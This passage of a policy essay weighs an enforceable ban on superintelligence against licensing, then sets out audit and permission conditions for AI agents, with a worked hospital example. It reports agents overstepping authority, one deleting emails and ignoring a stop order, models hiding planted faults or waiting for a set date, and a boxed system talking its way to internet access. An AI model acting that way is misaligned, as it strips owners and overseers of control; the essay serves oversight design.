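A limit on computation also needs regular revision. If developers cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take only about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. The limit would have to fall just as fast to keep forbidding the same models. Ordinary companies and universities would eventually have enough computing power to train some of them, so inspectors would have to watch far more computers.

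### Would a ban hold?

A training run of 10^25 operations could be hard to detect. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 3,200 of these chips and between 4 and 5 megawatts of electricity, roughly what a few thousand American homes use. A data centre of that size is small by the industry's standards, and a satellite photograph wouldn't show what its computers were doing. Inspectors would need to know who owned the chips and how the owners used them.

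MIRI's treaty would require owners to register clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s and keep them where inspectors can monitor them. A single group of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, but a developer could spread the work over many small groups. In theory, 20 such groups could reach the limit in about 90 days, although exchanging data over the internet would slow them down.

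Training on scattered machines already works on a small scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model called INTELLECT-1 on computers across three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the Sanders–Casar threshold. Advocates answer that a larger run would still need thousands of specialised chips, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments could track each new chip from the factory, which seems feasible if those companies cooperate, but they would also have to find the millions of chips already sold. The treaty would also forbid research into training methods that make violations harder to detect.

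A ban could also push AI work into secrecy. Evaluators such as METR can study dangerous behaviour inside Anthropic because the company works openly and gives them access. A secret project would have no outside evaluators, and its staff could face years in prison if they reported an accident. Advocates of a ban reply that secrecy would make the project much smaller and slower, since it couldn't openly recruit experts, raise billions of dollars or sell its product. Protection for whistleblowers would also help.

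That reply works better for companies than for governments. A military laboratory doesn't need investors or customers, and it is already set up to keep secrets. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar ban say it covers any "person or entity", but it's unclear whether that includes federal agencies. If it doesn't, the ban could move superintelligence research from companies to the armed forces.

Agreement between the United States and China is probably the hardest condition to meet. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries also agree to pause. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements, and its sponsors also want export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. But the American pause would start immediately, whatever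 China did.

Advocates can answer this objection with Trump's own claim that the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, it can safely stop for a while and negotiate. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping during Xi's visit in September. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". A large lead does make a short pause safer, but it doesn't protect the country during a permanent ban that China ignores.

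Whether both countries would want a ban depends on what they expect to happen to the one that builds superintelligence first. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 units from building it first if it stays in control, and to lose 100 if it doesn't. If its rival has stopped, it gains by building only when the chance of losing control is below about 9%. Even when the chance is higher, it may race if it expects its rival to build anyway, because stopping wouldn't protect it from the catastrophe. Each government therefore needs good evidence that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner, and reliable inspections to show that the other side has stopped.

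Governments have sometimes limited a ban to what they could verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections to detect them. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to limit very large training runs, which are easier to monitor, long before they could agree on a ban covering small or secret ones.

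### When a ban is the better rule

A ban beats licensing when it reduces the risk of catastrophe by enough to make up for the benefits it gives up. Let r(licence) and r(ban) be the chances of a catastrophe under each policy over the same period. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and V the value of the safe systems that only licensing would allow. The ban is better when:

[r(licence) − r(ban)] × L > V

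If L is 500 times V, the ban has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points to be justified. If the ban drives so much work into secrecy that it raises the risk, it isn't justified at any value of L, and a larger L makes the ban worse.

A ban makes more sense than licensing for a class of systems if nobody can yet show that any of them is safe, a single mistake would be permanent, inspectors can catch most violations before anyone finishes a dangerous system, and the main rivals are willing to stop. Superintelligence plausibly meets the first two conditions, but it is uncertain whether inspectors could catch most violations, and the rivals haven't agreed to stop. Today's frontier models are much weaker candidates for a ban because people already get a lot of value from them and their failures so far have been recoverable. Fully autonomous agents fall in between,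 depending on what they can access and how quickly someone can stop them.

Supporters of a ban can back audits as a way to learn when to stop, even if they don't trust an audit to approve superintelligence. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a governance researcher writing in a personal capacity welcomed Hawley's plan to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI before deployment, because it would keep the government informed and create an institution for later rules.

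Better evidence about audits could change minds on both sides. Supporters of a ban should become more willing to accept licensing if auditors kept finding planted faults in the strongest models, including faults developers had trained the models to hide, and if their success rate didn't fall from one generation to the next. They would also want a tested method for controlling systems more intelligent than their human supervisors. Supporters of licensing should move towards a ban if auditors' success rates fell with each generation, or if an approved model did serious harm of a kind its audit had supposedly ruled out.

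Governments could test whether a ban is enforceable before any treaty depended on it. They could ask one team to hide several large but harmless training runs and another to find them, using only the access a treaty would give its inspectors. If the inspectors found nearly all the runs before training finished, the case for a ban would be much stronger. If they missed many, a ban would mainly stop the developers who were willing to obey it.

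## When should an auditable system be allowed to act?

A regulator that licenses frontier models still has to decide what each one may do. The same model could answer questions about bus times in one product and move money between bank accounts in another, so a single decision about the model would not suit both. A licence to act should therefore cover a particular system, with stated tools and permissions, in a stated setting. Regulators would still need a separate licence for the model itself, because some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, exist wherever people use it.

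### Why the licence should list a system's affordances

A system's affordances are the tools, permissions and connections through which it can affect the world. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) traces harm back through its causes. A system's effects come from its behaviour, which depends on its affordances, capabilities and tendencies. Its capabilities and tendencies come from training, which depends on the data, the computing power and the developer's decisions. Auditors can look for problems anywhere in this chain, but affordances are the part a company can change in minutes, without retraining the system.

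Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any tools it needed. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the tools it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do by using those tools to get more tools. For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers may be able to find a calculator on the web.

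An auditor who tested only an AI system's listed tools could miss something the system can do indirectly. For example, an AI agent that maintains a hospital's appointment software might have no email account but be able to edit the booking code, which already sends reminders to patients. By changing that code, the agent could message every patient in the hospital.

Sharkey and colleagues want a new audit before any change to the database a system consults or to its affordances, including new tools, wider distribution, weaker guardrails or permission to learn during use. They warn that new standing instructions may also call for one, since instructions containing a manual for hacking software could teach a harmless system to hack. To avoid repeating the audit for trivial changes such as corrected typos, a licence could describe the range of changes the auditor had already tested and require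 a new audit only for changes outside it.

An agent can behave differently in a new setting even when its tools stay the same. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw started deleting emails without the approval of their owner, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. After it had worked well for weeks on her test inbox, she connected it to her real one and told it to suggest which emails to delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction when it compressed the messages to fit its memory.

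Licensing every setting separately could be very expensive. But if 300 hospitals bought the same appointment agent with the same connections, one audit could cover everything they had in common. Each hospital would only have to prove local facts, such as who is on call at night and whether its backups work. Systems that can't do much damage, such as one that only drafts text for a person to read, wouldn't need this kind of licence.

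### Seven conditions for permission

An authority should let a system act only if it meets all seven conditions below. Strength in one can't make up for failure in another. For example, a perfect record of a mistake does little to help a patient if nobody could reverse the mistake.

**The system in use should be the one the auditor examined**, because the audit doesn't cover any other. The operator can show this with a digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its tools, which changes if anyone alters them. If the model runs on another company's servers, the operator will need that company to keep the version fixed and give notice before changing it.

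The conditions a system acts in must also match those it was tested in. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the present situation. An agent that trades shares might have passed its tests in calm markets. In a crash, the test results would still be valid but would no longer apply, so the agent's authority would shrink, perhaps to recommending trades for a person to approve. Each change in authority gets a new number, and the system refuses any action approved under an old number, such as an order approved before the crash but still in a queue. Shajari has tested this only in simulated trading.

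**An auditable system should be allowed to take only the kinds of action its auditor tested.** Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, notes that the agents in AISI's July incident didn't need to escape their test environment, because it already let them do more than AISI intended. Written instructions don't close such a gap reliably. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs, according to SmarterArticles. The software around the agent should enforce the limits, and an auditor can check them by trying each forbidden action and confirming that the software blocks it.

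**Someone can trace every action to a responsible person or company.** Without a reliable record, investigators can't find the cause of a mistake or decide who should pay for it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, but only 49% can audit everything their agents do. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without approval and can't audit everything they do. An auditor could pick 100 past actions at random and ask the operator to show which version of the agent took each one, and on whose authority. The agent must not be able to edit the record.

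An auditable system should be allowed to act only if people can notice and reverse its mistakes before they do serious harm. Operators can measure how long noticing and reversing take by introducing harmless mistakes on purpose. Estimating how soon a mistake would do serious harm takes someone who knows the setting, such as a nurse who can say how long an urgent referral can safely wait.

**The operator must be able to withdraw permission in practice.** When Yue told her agent to stop, it kept deleting, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. An auditor should therefore hold an unannounced drill in which the person on duty cuts off the agent's access and checks that its queued tasks and any copies stop too. The operator also needs another way to do the work. If a hospital can no longer book patients without its agent, its staff will hesitate to switch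 the agent off.

**The remaining risk is below a stated limit.** The authority has to set the limit before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to fit the limit to the system. For frequent actions, a rough estimate of the serious faults to expect each year is:

N × q × m

Here N is the number of actions a year, q is the highest fault rate that is plausible given the test results, and m is the share of faults that the safeguards miss.

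**Someone can pay for the harm.** The operator could meet this condition with insurance or reserves that cover the worst loss the system could plausibly cause with its permissions. If no insurer will cover that loss and the operator can't afford it, people who never agreed to the risk will bear part of it.

### Osogami's limit on autonomous steps

These conditions don't settle how much freedom a system should have at the start. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Osogami thinks limits on training computation are inadequate for agents because much of their ability to plan comes from computation during use. His rule would let an agent take T steps once there is enough evidence that all runs of T − 1 steps carry very low risk.

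The formal version begins with an unknown risk score, g(z), for each run of actions z. A run is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Osogami assumes that the score can't jump suddenly, so that one extra step raises it by at most one unit. If a 10-step run z scores −1 or lower, then for any run z′ that is one step longer:

g(z′) ≤ g(z) + 1 ≤ 0

The 11-step run is therefore acceptable. The developer can't move to 12 steps yet, because the 11-step runs might score exactly zero, which would leave no margin. The developer first has to gather evidence that the 11-step runs also score −1 or lower.

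The proof depends on the assumption that risk rises gradually. An attack on other people's software might take 12 steps, of which the first 11 look like ordinary programming and the last publishes the malicious code. Tests of 11-step runs would find nothing wrong. Osogami accepts that the rule works only if no single action can be catastrophic, and he would forbid agents from taking catastrophic actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon. He also notes that an agent could behave well until a set date, by which time it would already be in use. A long record of safe short runs wouldn't reveal this.

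The rule could also be slow. If each new length required 3,000 runs without a failure, enough to limit the plausible failure rate to about 0.1%, raising the limit one step at a time from 10 to 1,000 would take 990 rounds and nearly 3 million runs. Raising the limit by 10% each round would cut this to about 49 rounds and 147,000 runs, but would require assuming that risk grows in proportion to length. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy and offers it as a baseline for further research.

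A developer applying for permission would submit a list of the agent's possible actions, the proposed step limit and the evidence from shorter runs. If the developer also defined what counts as a step, it could count ten actions as one, so the regulator should set that definition. The regulator should also prevent a person from restarting the count with a careless click, since 20 clicks would turn a 50-step limit into 1,000 steps.

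### Certificates for levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role left to the user. The appointment agent could work at any of their five levels:

| Level | User's role | How the appointment agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests code when a programmer asks for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with a programmer, who can take over at any time |
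| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it gets stuck or before an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Never asks; staff can read its logs and use an emergency off-switch |

An outside body, such as AISI or METR, would issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. The certificate would apply to a given model, instructions, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent stays within that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. A change to the agent or its environment would require renewal, which could be quick if the change was minor.

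An agent's autonomy level is a poor measure of danger by itself. An agent that can only use a calculator is harmless at level 5, while one that controls a bank account could do great damage at level 3. Feng and colleagues recognise this and treat an agent's range of tools separately from its autonomy. But they also count an AI system as a user if it gives another agent a task, so a level 4 agent could get all its approvals from a second AI. A licence should therefore state which approvals must come from a person.

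The proposed test also needs changing before a licensing authority could use it. It starts by giving the agent no help, then adds help until the agent completes enough of its tasks. This measures how much help the agent needs, but a licensing authority needs to know whether the agent stops and asks when it should, especially when it could easily finish the task alone.

### Machine-readable permission

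*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, January 2026) proposed a digital certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check automatically. The certificate would authorise a deployment, which the paper defines by the model, its data, its possible actions, the role of people, the shutdown controls and the intended use. The decision would also depend on the country and the field of work.

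Each deployment would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and would have to reach the threshold on every one. If each threshold were 80, a system that scored 40 for control and 95, 90, 88 and 92 for the other four would fail, even though its average is 81. In safety-critical work, the lower end of each score's uncertainty range would have to reach the threshold. The certificate could carry conditions, and it would expire on a set date unless the authority revoked it sooner.

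Requiring a pass on every score is sensible for the same reason that all seven conditions must hold. The rest is less convincing, since Saparning reports no trial of the scheme and nobody has an accepted way to score alignment out of 100. He defines the risk score as the expected harm but requires it to be high, so the scale is presumably reversed. The digital signatures would reveal any changes made to a test report after the developer filed it, but they would not detect a report that was false from the start.

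Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcement by refusing to cover a system without a valid certificate. This would put pressure on operators, but it could leave victims unpaid if an operator kept using a system that had lost its certificate. The insurer should have to compensate the victims first and then recover the money from the operator.

### The hospital's appointment agent

For example, the appointment agent might gain permission to act in stages, each requiring new evidence. It would first propose changes for staff to make, then make reversible changes itself while staff are on duty, and finally act alone at night.

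| Condition | Proposing changes | Making reversible changes | Acting alone at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited version | Staff record the version behind each proposal | Software checks the fingerprint before each change | A changed fingerprint blocks the agent at once |
| Tested actions | Reading code and writing proposals | Changing reminder wording, clinic hours and page layout | The same actions, retested with no staff present |
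| Traceable record | Each proposal and its reviewer | Each change and the manager responsible | The same, with an alert if the record stops |
| Noticing and undoing | Reviewers catch planted faults | Staff reverse test faults within 45 minutes | Software reverses test faults by itself |
| Withdrawal | Staff can close the agent's account | Daytime drill | Unannounced night drill, with booking on paper |
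| Remaining risk | Reviewers reject few proposals as dangerous | Faults stay rare, and none harms a patient | At most one serious fault in 20 years |
| Payment | The hospital's existing insurance | The supplier's insurance covers the agent's changes | Cover for a fault that spreads before morning |

At the proposal stage, the hospital learns which changes the agent handles well. Suppose it makes 600 proposals in six months and staff approve 570. Tired reviewers may approve almost anything, a problem Feng and colleagues call rubber-stamping. The security checklist *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* recommends having someone recheck a sample of approvals. The hospital could also mix 30 deliberately faulty proposals in with the real ones. If reviewers approved 12 of those, the 570 approvals would be weak evidence of the agent's reliability.

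Before letting the agent change anything, the hospital has to decide which changes it can reverse. Suppose software makes a test booking every 15 minutes and staff can restore the old version in 30. They would then correct most faults within 45 minutes, soon enough for a badly worded reminder. But restoring the old code wouldn't recall a wrong cancellation notice, and the patient might already have made other plans, so the agent should need approval to send any cancellation notice. A mistake in the rule that identifies urgent referrals could delay a cancer diagnosis for weeks before anyone noticed, so only staff should change that rule.

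At night, the engineer on call might take three hours to respond. The hospital could allow only changes that can't hurt anyone before morning, or it could prove that its software detects and reverses faults without help.

It would also need a better estimate of the risk. Suppose the agent will make 2,000 changes a year and has completed 3,000 realistic test changes without a serious fault, so that q is about 0.1%. If the safeguards have caught all of 30 planted faults, they might still miss about 10% of them. The estimate is then 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.2 serious faults a year, or one every five years, which is four times the hospital's limit.

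The hospital could meet the limit with 9,000 more clean test changes, or by planting 90 more faults and catching them all, which would reduce m to about 2.5%. Proving that the safeguards work therefore takes far fewer tests here than proving that the agent rarely makes mistakes. The calculation assumes that the planted faults are as hard to catch as real ones, which a separate team should check.

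An auditable system should gain permissions slowly and lose them quickly. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving an agent autonomy one skill at a time. Promotion requires evidence and a person's recorded approval, while a drop in quality leads to automatic demotion. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar plan for coding agents, which would lose their level if a model upgrade made their results worse. The security checklist suggests giving each level an expiry date and reconsidering it if, for example, staff have to undo two of the agent's actions in a quarter. Some of this is already in use. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which an agent may edit files in the user's own workflow folders but needs approval to submit any job.

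The hospital's permission doesn't bind anyone else. If the agent used a staff account to book scans on another company's website, that company might block it for being automated. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) would protect an agent from being blocked for that reason, but only if it had its user's authority, stayed within the user's own rights, kept records and could lose its access at any time. The paper's argument rests on an economic model with illustrative simulations, so it doesn't show how well certification would work in practice.

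Even after years of good results, the agent shouldn't be able to delete patient records, decide who is urgent, or change its own permissions, logs or monitoring. These limits correspond to level 4 at most, and the hospital would gain almost nothing from level 5. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses a different five-level scale and predicts that most real uses will stay in its lowest three levels. At the third level, agents carry out tasks while people supervise them and can interrupt or reverse the agents' actions.

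### Systems that learn in use

A system that learns during use gradually stops being the one the auditor examined. The appointment agent might write in its notes that staff always approve changes to clinic hours, and then stop asking for approval. Its behaviour would have changed although its model and tools had not. Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't automatically keep its authority after this kind of learning, even though it keeps the same name and passwords.

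The simplest solution is to separate learning from acting. A copy of the agent could learn all week while the approved version did the work, then replace it after passing the tests. For systems that have to learn continuously, Sharkey and colleagues say auditing must be continuous too. Nobody can repeat a full audit every hour, so such a system should get permission only for actions that fixed outside limits keep safe, whatever it learns. A spending cap of $100 a day, for example, would still apply after the agent learned something new.

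### Many agents at once

A limit of 50 steps means little if an agent can hand its work to another agent with 50 steps of its own. Osogami would therefore count the connected actions of all the agents together. This is feasible if one program controls them, or if they report their actions to one another, but he has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. For example, one hospital's agent might release unused appointments at midnight, and an insurance company's agent might immediately book them all for its own customers. Both agents could be within their limits while other patients found no appointments available. The owner of the shared booking system is best placed to prevent this, by capping the total number of actions that all outside agents can take.

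Copies of one agent create a different problem because they make the same mistakes. An update that cancels 100 appointments in one hospital would cancel 30,000 if 300 hospitals installed it on the same night. Insurance that is ample for one hospital could then be far too small. A licence should limit how fast an update can spread, perhaps by allowing only three hospitals to install it in the first week.

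### AI that does AI research

A system that helps build new AI models fails several of the conditions. It produces a new system that no auditor has examined. A flaw it introduces into training data may show up only months later, after other models have been trained on that data. The new model also has no past trials from which to estimate the remaining risk.

An audit of the finished model might not catch a flaw, since today's auditing tools often miss even planted faults. An authority could still let a system run experiments that people had chosen, on isolated machines with a fixed computing budget. Sharkey and colleagues propose that regulators approve high-risk training experiments in advance, and possibly require smaller ones first. No audit available today would justify letting a frontier system design, train and deploy its own successors without a person approving each one.

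### Acts that nobody can undo

Many ordinary actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, are irreversible, and forbidding them all would make most agents useless. Operators can often make such an action reversible by adding a delay. The hospital could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it. If a delay isn't practical, operators can limit the size of each action to keep any loss small enough to repay.

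If an action, such as switching off a city's power in winter, would cause a large loss that no delay can prevent, an AI system could recommend it, but a person should make the decision, with enough time and information to refuse. A clean record can't justify letting the system decide when the loss would be catastrophic, because that would take millions of trials resembling an emergency that has never happened.

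Restricting affordances also works less well as systems become more capable. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system whose only connection to the world is a terminal for talking to researchers. If it is capable enough, it might persuade them to give it internet access. An auditor could list all its tools and still not know what it could reach. Until auditors can work that out, an authority should refuse such a system permission to act, however well it has behaved in tests.
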